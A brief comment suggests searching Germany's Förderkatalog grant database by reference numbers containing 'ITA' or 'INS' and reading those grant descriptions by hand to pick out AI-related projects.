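Searching the Förderkatalog by reference number would work better for this line. One person could probably read the descriptions of all grants with "ITA" or "INS" in their numbers and pick out those about AI.
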